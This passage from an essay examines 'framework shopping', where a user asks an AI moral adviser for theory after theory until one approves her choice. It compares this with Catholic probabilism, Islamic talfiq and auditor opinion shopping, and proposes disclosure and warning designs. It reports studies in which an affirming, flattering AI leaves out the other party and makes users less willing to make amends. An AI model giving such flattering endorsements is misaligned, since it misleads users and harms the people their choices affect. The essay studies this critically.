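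The researchers scored deontological and utilitarian inclinations separately from the participants' answers, so one could rise without the other falling. Immediately after the discussions, people who had used the deontological version scored higher on deontology than the other group (d = 0.90), and people who had used the utilitarian version scored higher on utilitarianism (d = 0.98). Two weeks later, the gaps were still 0.53 and 0.73. In a second experiment, the changes extended to participants' views on social and political policies.

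Lyu and colleagues interpret the persistence as a sign that people had absorbed the principles. Some participants may have just remembered their decisions about the same 20 dilemmas, although memory would not explain the effect on policy views. Framework shopping differs mainly in exposure. Maya asked about a single case and got answers based on three theories. A user who shopped often and usually ended up with utilitarianism might gradually become more utilitarian, which would change how she judged cases she never asked the adviser about. If she instead used whichever theory supported what she wanted to do, she would not be pushed steadily in one direction.

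### Which effect the case against framework shopping can rest on

Moral licensing is too weak a basis for warning that an adviser's approval will make people behave worse elsewhere. The effect seems to be absent in private, and nobody appears to have shown that asking for advice produces it. There is better evidence that approval helps people justify the act they asked about. People who receive approval think themselves more in the right and are less inclined to make amends than people who receive criticism.

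None of these experiments let participants choose the ethical framework, so applying the results to Maya means assuming that approval still persuades someone who went looking for it. She knows about the refusals, which gives her a reason to discount the endorsement, but she also has a motive to forget them. In the closest experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to an affirming, a neutral and a challenging AI and then pick one to continue with. The affirming AI was picked by 54.6%, who tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. Those who picked the challenging AI were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. People may therefore enjoy approval without treating it as authoritative, although these participants were choosing a conversation partner rather than a verdict.

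For framework shopping to have this effect, even an accurate endorsement must change how users behave. Cheng and colleagues found that their approving AI mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, and suggest that this may be why users became less willing to make amends. A competent utilitarian answer would have to count the harm to Maya's first employer, and might even include a reminder to give as much notice as she can. If leaving out the other person causes most of the effect, an accurate endorsement should do less damage than flattery.

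Finally, the endorsement has to change what Maya does. A person who tries three frameworks to get a yes may be determined enough to withdraw without one. Even then, the adviser could influence how she does it. She may leave the employer to find out from an unanswered email when she would otherwise have telephoned, apologised and suggested another candidate. The experiments on repairing conflicts come closest to measuring this kind of harm, though they recorded only what people said they would do.

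## Telling an honest change of framework from a search for permission

Changing theory after an unwelcome answer is sometimes good moral reasoning. Giubilini and Savulescu describe a user who wants to be a utilitarian altruist and sets up their AI adviser accordingly. When it tells him to give most of his income to charity, he may conclude that a theory this demanding cannot be right and adopt another. They count this as progress, but his transcript would look much like Maya's.

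### Reflective equilibrium

Their defence of this user, the donor, appeals to reflective equilibrium. A person reaches this state by adjusting her principles and her judgements about cases until they cohere. In narrow reflective equilibrium, she does this within one moral perspective. The donor could remain a utilitarian and persuade himself that he has a duty to give a substantial part of his income, or give a third where the adviser had recommended half.

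Wide reflective equilibrium also involves balancing different moral perspectives against each other. The donor might move to an "easy rescue" utilitarianism, which requires people to do the most good only when the sacrifice is not too great. He might add religious or deontological elements, or leave utilitarianism altogether. Giubilini and Savulescu think most people cannot balance fundamental principles without help, which is one reason they want an adviser that gives counterintuitive answers.

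An unwelcome verdict can be evidence against a theory because a theory with a false implication is itself false. If utilitarianism implies that the donor must give away most of his income, he cannot coherently be more confident in utilitarianism than in that duty. If he is 90% sure that he has no such duty, he can be at most 10% confident in the theory. But if he is more confident in the theory than that, he could instead become less sure that he has no such duty, and logic alone does not determine which belief he should revise.

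The argument therefore depends on how far he can trust the judgement. The philosopher John Rawls, who named reflective equilibrium, wanted people to start from "considered judgements" and set aside judgements they make when upset, unsure or likely to gain. The donor stands to keep his money, so his judgement about himself is suspect. He can check it by asking whether a stranger on an average salary acts wrongly by keeping most of it. If Maya had believed before the second offer that people may drop out of jobs they have accepted, the Kantian verdict against doing so would have given her some reason to doubt Kantian ethics. A belief she formed after hearing the salary gives her much less reason.

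### What moral uncertainty allows

Most people are not certain of any ethical theory. Philosophers who study moral uncertainty represent a person's confidence in each theory as a credence, a number between 0 and 1, with the credences adding up to 1. Arguments and considered judgements can change these credences. How much a person would lose by obeying a theory should not change them, because Maya would lose just as much by keeping the first job whether or not Kant was right about promises.

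*Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (Gustafsson 2022) gives an example of an honest change. Someone has a credence of 0.5 in each of two theories. She knows that a new paper contains a compelling argument for one of them, but not which. Reading it will raise her credence in that theory to, say, 0.55 and lower her credence in the other to 0.45. Since the paper is equally likely to support either theory, the average of her possible future credences in each is still 0.5. A person who responds only to evidence cannot expect to move in a particular direction. But Maya could have predicted, if she had been frank with herself, that she would move towards whichever theory let her withdraw.

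Philosophers also disagree about how a person should act on her credences. In 2014, Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended My Favourite Theory, the view that a person may do whatever the theory she has most credence in permits. On the main rival view, she should choose the option with the highest expected moral value. To calculate an option's expected moral value, she multiplies each theory's score for it by her credence in that theory and adds the results.

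Suppose a user has credence 0.55 in one moral theory and 0.45 in another. One option scores 5 on the first theory and 1 on the second, while another option scores 4 on both. My Favourite Theory selects the first option because it scores higher on the theory she finds more likely. The rival view, which maximises expected value, selects the second because its expected value is 4, compared with 3.2 for the first. Defenders of My Favourite Theory reply that this calculation assumes a common scale, and that moral theories give no way to convert between their units.

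Gustafsson has since rejected My Favourite Theory, with an argument that needs no exchange rate between theories. Suppose that whichever theory the new paper supports, the reader will face a choice between an option that scores 5 on that theory and 1 on the other, and an option that scores 4 on both. Under My Favourite Theory, she always takes the riskier option. Whichever theory is true, the paper has a 55% chance of supporting it, so her plan has an expected score of 3.2 on that theory. Always taking the safer option would score 4 on both, so her plan is worse according to every theory she takes seriously.

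A framework shopper can also exploit the two approaches in different ways. Suppose Maya's credences are 0.40 in Kantian ethics, 0.35 in act utilitarianism and 0.25 in contractualism. Under My Favourite Theory, she only has to move three percentage points from Kantian ethics to utilitarianism to get permission to withdraw. Suppose she instead weighs all three theories, scoring withdrawal at −3 on the two that forbid it and +4 on utilitarianism, with keeping the job at 0. She would then have to raise her credence in utilitarianism by about eight points. But she could get the same result without changing her credences if she adjusted the exchange rate between the theories, for example by scoring the utilitarian benefit at 6 instead of 4.

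Someone who is unsure can also look for an option that no theory forbids. *Uncertainty and Utilitarianism* gives the example of a person who doubts whether eating meat is permissible and can avoid the risk by eating vegetables. If utilitarianism and care ethics merely permit Maya to withdraw, all five frameworks allow her to keep the first job, so keeping it is the safe choice. If utilitarianism instead requires her to withdraw, neither choice is safe.

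### Different considerations in different cases

Pluralists hold that there are several basic moral considerations and that no single theory yields them all. The philosopher W. D. Ross listed duties such as keeping promises, making amends and helping others, and thought people must weigh them in each case. Particularists such as Jonathan Dancy go further, arguing that a fact that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing in another. If you borrowed a book from someone, that is normally a reason to return it to him, but perhaps not if he stole it from a library.

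On either view, a person can honestly appeal to a promise in one case and a parent's needs in another. But both views concern differences between cases, and Maya's case hadn't changed between her first request and her third. A pluralist might well consult three theories about one case to identify the relevant considerations. She would then weigh all three answers, whereas Maya dropped two of them.

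In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) propose a mathematical way to let credences in theories vary with the situation. They multiply the credence in each theory by a factor, above 0 and at most 1, that represents how well the theory can judge a particular action in that context. They then rescale the results to add up to 1.

Szabo and Modgil's example is a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade. It can save either an unconscious patient or a stock of insulin that many diabetics may need. It starts with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology. The utilitarian case for saving the insulin depends on how long the blockade will last, which the robot doesn't have the time or computing power to predict well. Szabo and Modgil therefore multiply the credence in utilitarianism by 0.1 for that option. This gives 0.06 for utilitarianism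 and 0.4 for deontology, or about 0.13 and 0.87 after rescaling.

Someone could use the same method to excuse almost anything. Szabo and Modgil prove that, for any starting credences and any desired ones, some set of contextual factors will turn the first into the second. Suppose Maya starts with credences of 0.7 in Kantian ethics and 0.3 in utilitarianism, and wants 0.1 and 0.9. She only has to claim that her situation reduces the Kantian factor to 1/21 and leaves the utilitarian factor at 1.

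Because the factors can differ between actions, an action can win even when every theory ranks it lower. In a variant of the robot's case, the insulin scores 1 under one form of utilitarianism and 4 under another, while the patient scores 0 and 3. The insulin scores higher under both, but the patient wins by 2.61 to 2.2 because the adjusted credences give the second theory, where scores are higher, more weight for the patient than for the insulin. Szabo and Modgil regard this as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every subgroup reverses in the total, rather than as a defect.

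Szabo and Modgil do not claim that people ought to adjust their credences with these formulas. The formulas contain nothing to stop abuse, so any restraint has to come from the choice of factors. A legitimate factor should describe how reliable a theory is in the situation, and Maya should be able to state it without knowing the verdict. It should also apply to anyone else in the same position. Their examples include limited time for calculation, uncertainty about consequences and situations that were not foreseen when a rule was made. These do not help Maya much. Her uncertainty about how long the first post would stay empty weakens the utilitarian verdict, and a better offer is hardly an unforeseen situation for the rule about keeping promises.

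They also imagine a traveller, Sally, who chooses Malaga over Lanzarote after comparing the trips' carbon footprints. Her AI assistant reminds her that she usually prefers good-value hotels, which would favour Lanzarote. She replies that the hotel matters less this time because the weather will be good and she will spend little time indoors. Her reason is convenient, but a forecast of rain would count against it, and the assistant remembers her reason for later trips. Maya gave no such reason when she asked for another theory.

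### Rationalization and its defenders

In *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016) say that a person rationalizes when she favours a conclusion because of something that is poor evidence for it, such as self-interest, and this influence then biases which justifications she finds and accepts. The justification she settles on leaves the influence out.

In their example, a newspaper seller accidentally gives Dana a $20 bill in her change instead of a $1 bill. She tells herself that he should not be selling newspapers if he cannot count, that he has sold her wet papers before, and that everyone keeps extra change. If she had seen this happen to somebody else, she would have thought it plainly wrong to keep the money.

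People can legitimately look for reasons to support a conclusion they already hold. If an ice cream manufacturers' group published a study claiming that eating a lot of ice cream adds three years to life, a reader would be right to expect flaws and look for them. The reader has good grounds for suspicion, but Dana's only reason is wanting to keep the money.

Schwitzgebel and Ellis also require some sincerity, so a shopper who only wants something presentable to tell the employer is not rationalizing.

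They argue that rationalization makes people overconfident, hinders criticism and gets in the way of honest discussion. In *Rationalization* (2016), a blogger responds that none of these objections seems particularly strong. At least two of them are serious for framework shopping. A user who forgets the refusals will be overconfident, and criticism will have little effect on her, because if the employer refuted the utilitarian argument, she could ask the adviser for another from care ethics.

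Cushman (2020) offers a more ambitious defence in *Rationalization is rational*. People often act from instinct, habit or social norms, without reasoning. Afterwards they invent beliefs and desires that would have made the act rational, and adopt them. Cushman calls this a "useful fiction", because those non-rational influences contain information that the new beliefs can capture. For instance, an infant who instinctively backs away from a drop may conclude that heights are dangerous. The belief did not cause the act, but it is true and will be useful later. Cushman links this process to reflective equilibrium, in which people also revise their explicit principles in response to reactions they cannot at first explain.

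On this argument, Maya's strong pull towards helping her parent might reflect something about family obligations that Kantian ethics, as her adviser applied it, had left out, and switching theories could be her way of learning from it. But Cushman's account concerns actions people have already performed, and Maya can still decide either way. To cover her case, the argument would have to extend to inclinations, and it would then matter which inclination moved her. Her attachment to her parent may carry moral information, but her wish for a higher salary is little evidence of what she owes the employer.

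Cushman claims only that rationalization helps on average, and some of the experiments he cites show people rationalizing when they have nothing to learn from. In one, researchers tricked people into thinking they had subliminally chosen between holidays in places such as Greece and Thailand. Those who believed they had chosen Greece came to like it more, although they had never chosen it.

In a commentary on Cushman's article, Sarnecka objects that rationalization sometimes leads to better decisions by making people's beliefs less accurate. On this view, it mainly helps by making people more predictable, and so more attractive to cooperate with. That would be a poor defence of framework shopping, because an employer can more easily rely on a person who keeps to one principle, even a self-serving one, than on one who changes principles whenever they become inconvenient.

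Schwitzgebel and Ellis offer two questions for detecting rationalization. Would the person have stayed about as confident if her justification had not been available? Would she have found that justification good enough if she had not wanted the conclusion? Together with the arguments above, these questions suggest four tests Maya could try on herself.

### Changing places with the employer

The first test is whether Maya would accept the new framework if the employer used it to decide how to treat her. Act utilitarianism would let him drop her a week before she started if hiring a better candidate would produce more total benefit. If Maya would object that he had promised her the job, she still believes such promises bind people and has made an exception for herself.

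The test of exchanging places can wrongly condemn an honest person. Someone who would benefit from the donor's money might prefer the more demanding theory, so a donor who imagined himself in that person's place might reject his own change of view out of self-interest. It helps to ask whether he would accept the reasoning, not whether he would like the result. Care ethicists may also object that the test is biased against them. They think Maya has responsibilities to her parent that the employer does not share, and the test is much closer to Kantian ethics and contractualism than to their own view.

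The test can also pass someone who is searching for permission. A cynic who thinks everyone breaks commitments when it benefits them might not mind if others broke their commitments to her, and would pass because her standards are low.

### Accepting the framework's unwelcome verdicts

Act utilitarianism gives Maya's parent no special weight, so it might require her to take the better-paid job and send the extra money to strangers who need it more. If she rejects that conclusion without explanation, she has taken one convenient answer from utilitarianism without accepting the theory behind it. The donor would do better on this test if he adopted easy-rescue utilitarianism and accepted that he must still give whenever the cost to him is small.

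A person can accept a verdict without obeying it. O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer (2022), in *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants*, distinguish being mistaken about one's values from failing to live up to them. Their example is Flora, who might conclude that she ought to be a vegetarian and still order the roast beef. She would be weak-willed, but her change of view could be sincere.

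The test is also too strict for pluralists and particularists, who may follow a utilitarian argument in one case without accepting the utilitarian verdict in the next. They should, however, be able to explain how the cases differ. Someone still working towards reflective equilibrium may also adopt a theory and then honestly drop it because she cannot believe another of its implications.

Insincere users can pass the test by accepting verdicts that will never require them to give anything up. Maya could agree, for example, that billionaires must give away their fortunes. The test is more informative when she expects the unwelcome verdict to apply to her, but such a case may not come up until long after she has left the first job.

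### Naming a reason besides this verdict

The donor can object that utilitarianism leaves nobody enough room for a life of their own, an objection that applies to everyone. Maya might say that Kantian ethics is too rigid. Her reason would be more convincing if she had held it before the second offer arrived, or if she also objected to rigid rules when they protected her. Over lunch, Flora's friends lead her to question her assumption that ecosystems matter only as a means to other things. Her change of view is easier to accept as honest, because she has nothing obvious to gain from it and it may make her choice of meal harder.

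An AI adviser makes this test easy to pass dishonestly, because it can supply objections to Kant in seconds. O'Neill and colleagues worry that such assistants will lead people to adopt beliefs without adequate reasons, but a user can also collect good reasons that did not influence her. Schwitzgebel and Ellis describe a graduate student, Mitchell, who hates Kant's writing style and embraces the first harsh critique he finds. He could repeat its arguments accurately, but he would happily swap them for others.

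The test can also be unfair to someone who changes her mind because of a single case. Kant argued that it is wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where a friend is hiding. A reader who rejects his theory for that reason alone is not shopping. Maya should exclude the burden the verdict places on her, but she may still count the verdict's implausibility as evidence. Even then, people who have good reasons for changing their minds but cannot put them into words would fail the test.

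### Questioning a welcome verdict equally

Maya does worst on this test because she accepted the first answer that gave her permission without questioning it. If the Kantian answer had been favourable, she would probably have ended the conversation after one request. But she can still correct this by testing the utilitarian answer with her hardest questions before she withdraws.

Equal scrutiny is not always appropriate, as the ice cream study shows. A committed utilitarian who asks for a Kantian verdict may reasonably question it more closely than an answer based on a theory she has examined for years. She would fail the test despite doing nothing wrong. Someone else could pass by accepting both welcome and unwelcome answers without thinking about either, or by asking searching questions after she has made up her mind.

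People may also be unable to say how they would have reacted to a different answer. Schwitzgebel and Ellis think the biases involved mostly operate outside awareness, so a sincere claim to have been even-handed is weak evidence. Maya would learn more by showing the utilitarian answer to a friend with no stake in the job and seeing what he questioned.

Schwitzgebel and Ellis treat their two questions as diagnostic signs, not as a definition, because rationalization comes in degrees and a biased search sometimes turns up an excellent argument. Likewise, even if Maya failed all four tests, utilitarianism could still be true and withdrawing could still be permissible. But she would have no good reason to trust utilitarianism more than she did before the second offer, or to discount the two refusals that came before its permission.

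## Remedies tried in Catholic casuistry, Islamic law and auditing

Maya can test her own motives only if she wants to know the result. Catholic confessors, Muslim jurists and financial regulators have all dealt with people who look for an authority that will approve what they want to do, and none relied on self-examination alone.

### Probabilism and the charge of laxism

Casuistry is moral reasoning through particular cases. In the 16th and 17th centuries, Catholic theologians wrote large collections of cases for priests hearing confessions, and they often disagreed. According to *Christian Moral Principles*, the Church expected a person in doubt to find an authoritative solution and obey it, but the approved theologians gave conflicting ones.

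In 1577 Bartholomew Medina, a Spanish Dominican, proposed that a person could follow a "probable" opinion even when the opposite opinion was more probable. According to the Catholic Encyclopedia's *Probabilism* (1911), an opinion was solidly probable if its arguments, or the standing of those who held it, could win the assent of many prudent people; the word did not refer to a calculated chance. Most probabilists thought the support of five or six learned and prudent theologians was enough to make an opinion probable, if they had reached it independently and no decisive argument or official ruling stood against it. One theologian of exceptional authority could also be enough.

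Probabilists mainly argued that a doubtful law does not bind. A law binds people only once the lawgiver has made it known, and probabilists held that a prohibition has not been made known if there are serious grounds for thinking it does not exist. They added that ordinary people cannot rank several respectable opinions by strength, so a rule requiring them to would be useless in practice.

Opponents accepted that a law does not bind when the arguments for and against it are about equal. But they denied that the law is doubtful in the same sense when the arguments for it are clearly stronger. They said it would beg the question to assume that any solid argument against the law cancels the obligation.

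Probabilism also permitted less than its reputation suggests. Mausbach, in *Catholic Moral Teaching*, argues that it never allowed people to act against their own convictions, so a person who was morally certain of a duty could not escape it by citing someone else's opinion. People also could not rely on opposite opinions on the same occasion. A priest who ate meat on the ground that Friday was probably over could not also put off Friday's night prayer on the ground that the day probably wasn't over.

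Probabilists also did not apply their rule where another person had an established right. Someone unsure whether he had repaid a debt had to pay at least part of it, in proportion to his doubt. If accepting the job gave the first employer a right to Maya's services, she could not override that right by citing a respectable theory. If it did not, a probabilist might let her follow the utilitarian verdict, even though withdrawing is forbidden under three of the five frameworks.

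Critics feared laxism, the view that even slight support makes an opinion safe to follow. The Catholic Encyclopedia records their complaint that five or six serious authors could easily be found for opinions that "right-minded men consider lax". A simple calculation supports them. If each authority independently permits a wrong action one time in five, a person who secretly searches among fifty has about a 98% chance of finding at least five who permit it.

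Blaise Pascal attacked the system in his *Provincial Letters*, published under a pseudonym in 1656 and 1657. Pope Alexander VII condemned the letters in 1657. In the fifth letter, a Jesuit tells the narrator that a single weighty author can make an opinion probable. He also cites a theologian who allowed advisers to contradict their own views if the person asking would prefer that answer. A chatbot does much the same for Maya when it argues from whichever framework she names. But Pascal chose his quotations to ridicule the Jesuits, so the letters are poor evidence of what ordinary confessors did.

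Alexander nevertheless condemned 45 laxist propositions himself in 1665 and 1666, including the claim that an opinion in a modern author's book counts as probable until Rome is known to have rejected it. Innocent XI condemned another 65 in 1679. One was that a person always acts prudently when relying on any probability, however slight. Another was that a judge may decide a case on the less probable opinion. These decrees rejected particular lax claims but not probabilism itself.

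A stricter rule, probabiliorism, allowed a person to follow the opinion favouring liberty only if it was more probable than the opposing opinion. The table compares this rule with its rivals. Its definitions come from the Catholic Encyclopedia, except those of the two extreme positions, which come from the text of the same article at Catholic Answers.

| System | Support needed before acting on the opinion that permits | What became of it |
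|---|---|---|
| Rigorism | Most probable, if not certain | Alexander VIII condemned its strictest form in 1690 |
| Probabiliorism | More probable than the opinion that forbids | Had largely disappeared by 1911 |
| Equiprobabilism | Equal or nearly equal, if the doubt is whether a law exists | Still had many followers in 1911 |
| Probabilism | Solid, even if the opposing opinion has more | Most 19th-century theologians accepted it |
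| Laxism | Slight | Innocent XI condemned it in 1679 |

The Dominicans urged probabiliorism on their members in 1656, and in 1680 Innocent XI ordered the head of the Jesuits to let members of the order write in favour of it. The Jesuit Thyrsus González still could not publish his book defending probabiliorism until 1694, seven years after he became head of the order. Quantin (2015) recounts in *Catholic Moral Theology, 1550–1800* that critics from about 1650 attacked probabilism and casuistry together for favouring laxity, and that rigorism gradually spread through the whole Church.

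The stricter threshold did not last. Probabilists objected that it placed an intolerable burden on anxious people, who would have to work out which of two learned opinions was stronger before they could act. Alphonsus Liguori, the most influential moral theologian of the 18th century, began as a probabiliorist, moved to probabilism and ended as an equiprobabilist. The ban on relying on slight support survived, and Catholic theologians no longer defend laxism. The ban succeeded as doctrine, but nobody counted how many penitents kept looking for a lenient confessor.

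### Concession-seeking and talfiq in Islamic law

Sunni Islam has four surviving schools of law, the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali. They recognise one another as legitimate but differ on many rulings, so a Muslim who finds one school's ruling burdensome can often find an easier one in another. Jurists call picking out the easiest rulings *tatabbu' al-rukhas*, the pursuit of concessions. *Talfiq* means combining rulings from different schools, often within a single act. Ahmed Fekry Ibrahim's *Pragmatism in Islamic Law* (2015) treats both as forms of "pragmatic eclecticism".

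Marriage is a standard example of talfiq. The Hanafi school lets an adult woman marry without a guardian but requires witnesses to the contract. The Maliki school requires a guardian but does not require witnesses when the contract is made. A couple who followed the more lenient rule from each school could marry without a guardian or witnesses at the contract, but both schools would consider the marriage invalid.

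Jurists who forbade concession-seeking argued that it lets people's desires decide which rulings they follow. Al-Shatibi, who wrote in 14th-century Granada, held that one purpose of religious law is to free people from the rule of their own whims. On this view, a person who picks the ruling she likes best is still following her whims, only with a jurist's support. According to a saying attributed to Ahmad ibn Hanbal, after whom the Hanbali school is named, a man who follows one city's jurists on drink, another's on music and a third's on temporary marriage is a sinner, even though each opinion had respectable defenders.

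*Pemikiran Ulama Muta’akhkhirin Berhubung Pengamalan Konsep Talfiq Dalam Penyelesaian Hukum Syarak* (Jamaludin, Pauzi and colleagues, 2023), a study of later jurists' views, identifies three objections to talfiq. It can produce a result that most scholars reject, it encourages people to hunt for concessions, and it harms religion. The marriage example illustrates the first objection. That objection does not apply to Maya's framework shopping, because she takes her whole verdict from utilitarianism. She would come closer to talfiq if she used contractualism to argue that acceptance is not binding and care ethics to argue that she owes the employer no apology.

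Other jurists saw little wrong with choosing the easier ruling. Ibn al-Humam, a 15th-century Hanafi, said he knew of nothing in reason or revelation that forbade it. He could appeal to a report that the Prophet chose the easier of two options unless it was sinful. Defenders also pointed out that God had not commanded anyone to follow one particular school, and that a person without legal training follows whichever qualified jurist she asks. Al-Qarafi, a 13th-century Maliki, recorded an intermediate position that let people move between schools unless the result was something every school would reject, such as a marriage without a guardian, witnesses or dower.

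The usual remedy was to follow one school and leave it only for a good reason. People who wanted a school's easy rulings then had to accept its hard ones too, but the remedy could trap people whom their own school served badly. Under the classical Hanafi rule, a woman whose husband had disappeared might have to wait until people of his age had died before she could remarry. Maliki law allowed her to seek release after four years. In the 1930s the Indian Hanafi scholar Ashraf Ali Thanawi recommended borrowing the Maliki rule, and a 1939 statute in British India let a wife seek a divorce once her husband had been missing for four years. Wives in this position had good reason to want the Maliki rule, and the jurists who borrowed it were responding to a serious need.

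Adherence to one school did not end the practice. Leading jurists in 19th-century Cairo were still writing against talfiq, while critics of the Ottoman civil code wanted lawmakers to use more of it. Modern states have since used it openly, and Indonesia's official compilation of Islamic law draws on several schools. A legislature combines rulings before a particular dispute arises, and the result binds even the people it disadvantages. A private person who combines rulings after learning what each school says does not risk being bound by an unfavorable one.

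People can also reach more jurists than before. IIIT's *Collective Ijtihad Regulating Fatwa in Postnormal Times* describes "chaos" in the issuing of fatwas, jurists' opinions on questions put to them. It proposes that scholars deliberate together on new questions instead of answering alone. A questioner who accepted the group's authority could then no longer get a ruling from the one scholar who disagreed with the rest. As with confession, there seem to be no figures on how often ordinary believers choose a ruling because it is easy, so no one can say how far either remedy has changed their behaviour.

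### Opinion shopping and the disclosure rule

An auditor examines a company's accounts and reports whether they give a fair picture of its finances. A clean opinion reassures investors and lenders, whereas a qualified opinion warns them of a problem. Companies may change auditors, often for ordinary reasons such as cost, and accounting standards leave room for honest disagreement. A company abuses this freedom, a practice called opinion shopping, when its auditor objects to its accounts and it looks for another who will accept them.

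The United States responded by requiring disclosure. When a public company changes its auditor, Item 304 of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation S-K requires the company to say whether the old auditor resigned or was dismissed, and whether that auditor's report for either of the last two years was adverse or qualified. The company must also describe any disagreement over accounting, disclosure or the scope of the audit that the auditor would have mentioned in a report if it had not been settled. This includes disagreements in which the company eventually gave way.

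In 1988 the Commission extended the rule to consultations with the new auditor before its appointment. The rule now covers the last two full financial years and any months between them and the appointment. A company must disclose that it asked the new auditor how to account for a particular transaction, or what opinion to expect, if the auditor gave written advice, or oral advice that was an important factor in the company's decision. It must also disclose any discussion with the new auditor of a matter on which the old auditor had disagreed. In both cases, the company must report what the new auditor advised and whether it consulted the old one on the same issue.

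The rule requires the company to show its account to the former auditor and ask for a letter to the Commission stating whether the auditor agrees with it. Investors therefore hear from the auditor that refused and do not have to rely on the company's honesty alone. But the company must disclose consultations only with the firm it goes on to hire, so it could consult three others without reporting it. And if the threat of dismissal persuades the existing auditor to give way, the company does not change auditors and Item 304 requires no disclosure.

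Early research suggested that opinion shopping mostly failed. Chow and Rice (1982), in *Qualified Audit Opinions and Auditor Switching*, found that US companies changed auditors more often after a qualified opinion, but those that switched were no more likely to get a clean opinion the next year than those that stayed. This comparison can be misleading if the companies that switch are in worse shape. Suppose a struggling company has a 90% chance of an unfavourable report from its old auditor and a 70% chance from a new one. Switching would help it, but it would still be much more likely to get an unfavourable report than a typical company that stayed.

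In *Do Companies Successfully Engage in Opinion-Shopping?* (2000), Clive Lennox used data on British companies to model how the chance of an unfavourable audit report depended on a company's finances, its previous report and whether it had changed auditors. He then estimated that chance for each company both with and without a change, so that he could compare its actual choice with the alternative. Companies tended to make the choice with the lower estimated chance, and Lennox concluded that they did shop successfully for opinions, in some cases by keeping a lenient auditor.

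His conclusion rests on predictions of reports that were never written. Those predictions could be wrong if the model left out something that affected both the decision to switch and the auditor's opinion. However, later studies using similar methods reached similar conclusions. Newton, Persellin and colleagues (2016), in *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition*, found signs that US companies shopped for opinions on their internal controls, the procedures that guard against error and fraud in the accounts. Shopping was more common where audit firms competed harder for clients. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Do Audit Clients Successfully Engage in Opinion Shopping?*, found that Chinese companies successfully shopped among individual partners, which a company can do without leaving its audit firm.

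The American result came long after Item 304 took effect, so disclosure has not eliminated opinion shopping, though it may have reduced it. None of these studies compares similar companies with and without the rule, and Lennox's companies were not subject to it.

### Three kinds of remedy

These institutions tried to require stronger support for an opinion, keep people with one authority, or make them disclose their search for other opinions. Each remedy could be adapted to an AI moral adviser, with different results for Maya.

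Probabiliorism and collective fatwas raise the support needed before an action counts as permissible. An adviser could do the same by calling an action permissible only if at least three of the five frameworks allow it. In the earlier model of five independent frameworks, this rule would let through about 6% of wrong actions, compared with 67% when one permission is enough, and would block about 6% of permissible ones. Maya's withdrawal would fail because only two frameworks allow it. The list of frameworks must stay fixed, though, or the rule will have the same weakness as relying on five or six theologians. A majority of ethical theories also has no authority over someone with good reasons to believe a minority one.

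Following a single school of law keeps a person with one authority, and an AI adviser could likewise hold users to one framework. Maya would then have had to accept the Kantian refusal along with any Kantian permission she received later. But someone with an honest reason to switch, like the wife of the missing husband, would also be bound unless the adviser could recognise such reasons. Muslim jurists could at least ask whether a hardship was real, whereas an adviser has only the user's description to go on.

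Item 304 requires a company to disclose its search but leaves it free to choose its auditor. The nearest equivalent for Maya would be a record of all three verdicts, attached to any endorsement she showed the employer. A former auditor can correct a company's account, but nobody represents the Kantian framework who could correct Maya's, so the adviser would have to supply the record. The record would also have to cover other advisers, because Maya could ask one chatbot her first two questions and another her third.

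The comparison with auditing is weakest when nobody else relies on the answer. Investors need an auditor's report because they cannot inspect the accounts themselves, and the law can penalise a company that misleads them. The employer is in a similar position if Maya cites utilitarianism to him, because he cannot see her conversation. But many people ask a moral question only to settle their own minds. Disclosure would tell such a user only what she had already read, although it might make the refusals harder to forget. Requiring her to report her search to someone else would be an intrusion, and perhaps no one would have a right to receive the report.

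## Warning that frameworks disagree, or showing every verdict at once

Even in a private conversation, an AI adviser could tell Maya that ethical frameworks disagree about her case, though she hasn't asked. It could warn her of the disagreement without listing the verdicts, or it could show her every framework's verdict at once, whichever framework she asked for. Either way, she can still choose a framework. The hope is that a user who knows about the disagreement will find it harder to treat one endorsement as the whole answer.

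### Writing the warning

A designer has to decide which moral questions trigger the warning. If all of them did, users would probably stop reading it. It would also mislead them, because people who disagree about ethical theory often agree about a case. *Moral theories in teaching applied ethics* (Lawlor, 2007) gives the example of killing a healthy person to use his organs to save two others. Almost everyone thinks this is wrong, though utilitarians and deontologists disagree deeply about why.

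The trigger should therefore be a conflict between verdicts. When Maya asks for a Kantian answer, the adviser could also work out the other four frameworks' verdicts and compare all five before replying. It would then need a threshold for how much disagreement triggers a warning. In the earlier model of five independent frameworks, all five agree on only 33% of questions, so a warning that appears whenever even one framework differs from the rest would appear on the other 67%. Requiring at least two frameworks in the minority would reduce that to 26%.

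The higher threshold also reduces false warnings caused by the adviser's own mistakes. With the 10% error rate supposed earlier, the adviser would report at least one false dissent in 41% of the cases where all five frameworks really agree, but two or more in only 8%. The drawback is that the user would not hear about a single dissenting framework, which may be right. Maya's case splits three to two, so it would trigger the warning under either rule.

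The wording matters too. "Ethical theories disagree about this" gives Maya nothing to think about and hints that a friendlier theory is available. A better warning would name the considerations on which the frameworks divide. Before she chose a framework, Maya might read:

> Ethical frameworks give different answers about whether you may withdraw. Some give most weight to your acceptance, because the employer relied on it and turned other candidates away. Others give most weight to the good the extra pay would do, or to your parent's needs. Your choice of framework may decide the answer, so it is better to choose one you would still accept if it required you to keep the job.

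Maya would see this while she could still choose a framework on its merits. Tetlock found that accountability reduced bias only when people knew of it beforehand, which gives some support for warning early. But a determined shopper who sees an early warning also learns that a search is likely to succeed.

A warning after the utilitarian endorsement would remind Maya that she had not settled the matter, but after the Kantian refusal it would suggest that she try another framework. A designer could avoid the second effect by warning only after endorsements, but then an honest user who received a harsh and questionable refusal would not be told that many thoughtful people reject that verdict.

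A fairer arrangement would give the warning before any verdict and then follow every verdict, welcome or not, with the strongest objection to it. After the utilitarian answer, the adviser would point out to Maya that the employer had turned people away because she accepted, and ask what she would say to him about that. After the Kantian answer, the adviser would point out that both sides of an employment contract may understand it to allow withdrawal with notice. She could consider that objection without switching from Kantian ethics to another theory.

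### False balance and silence

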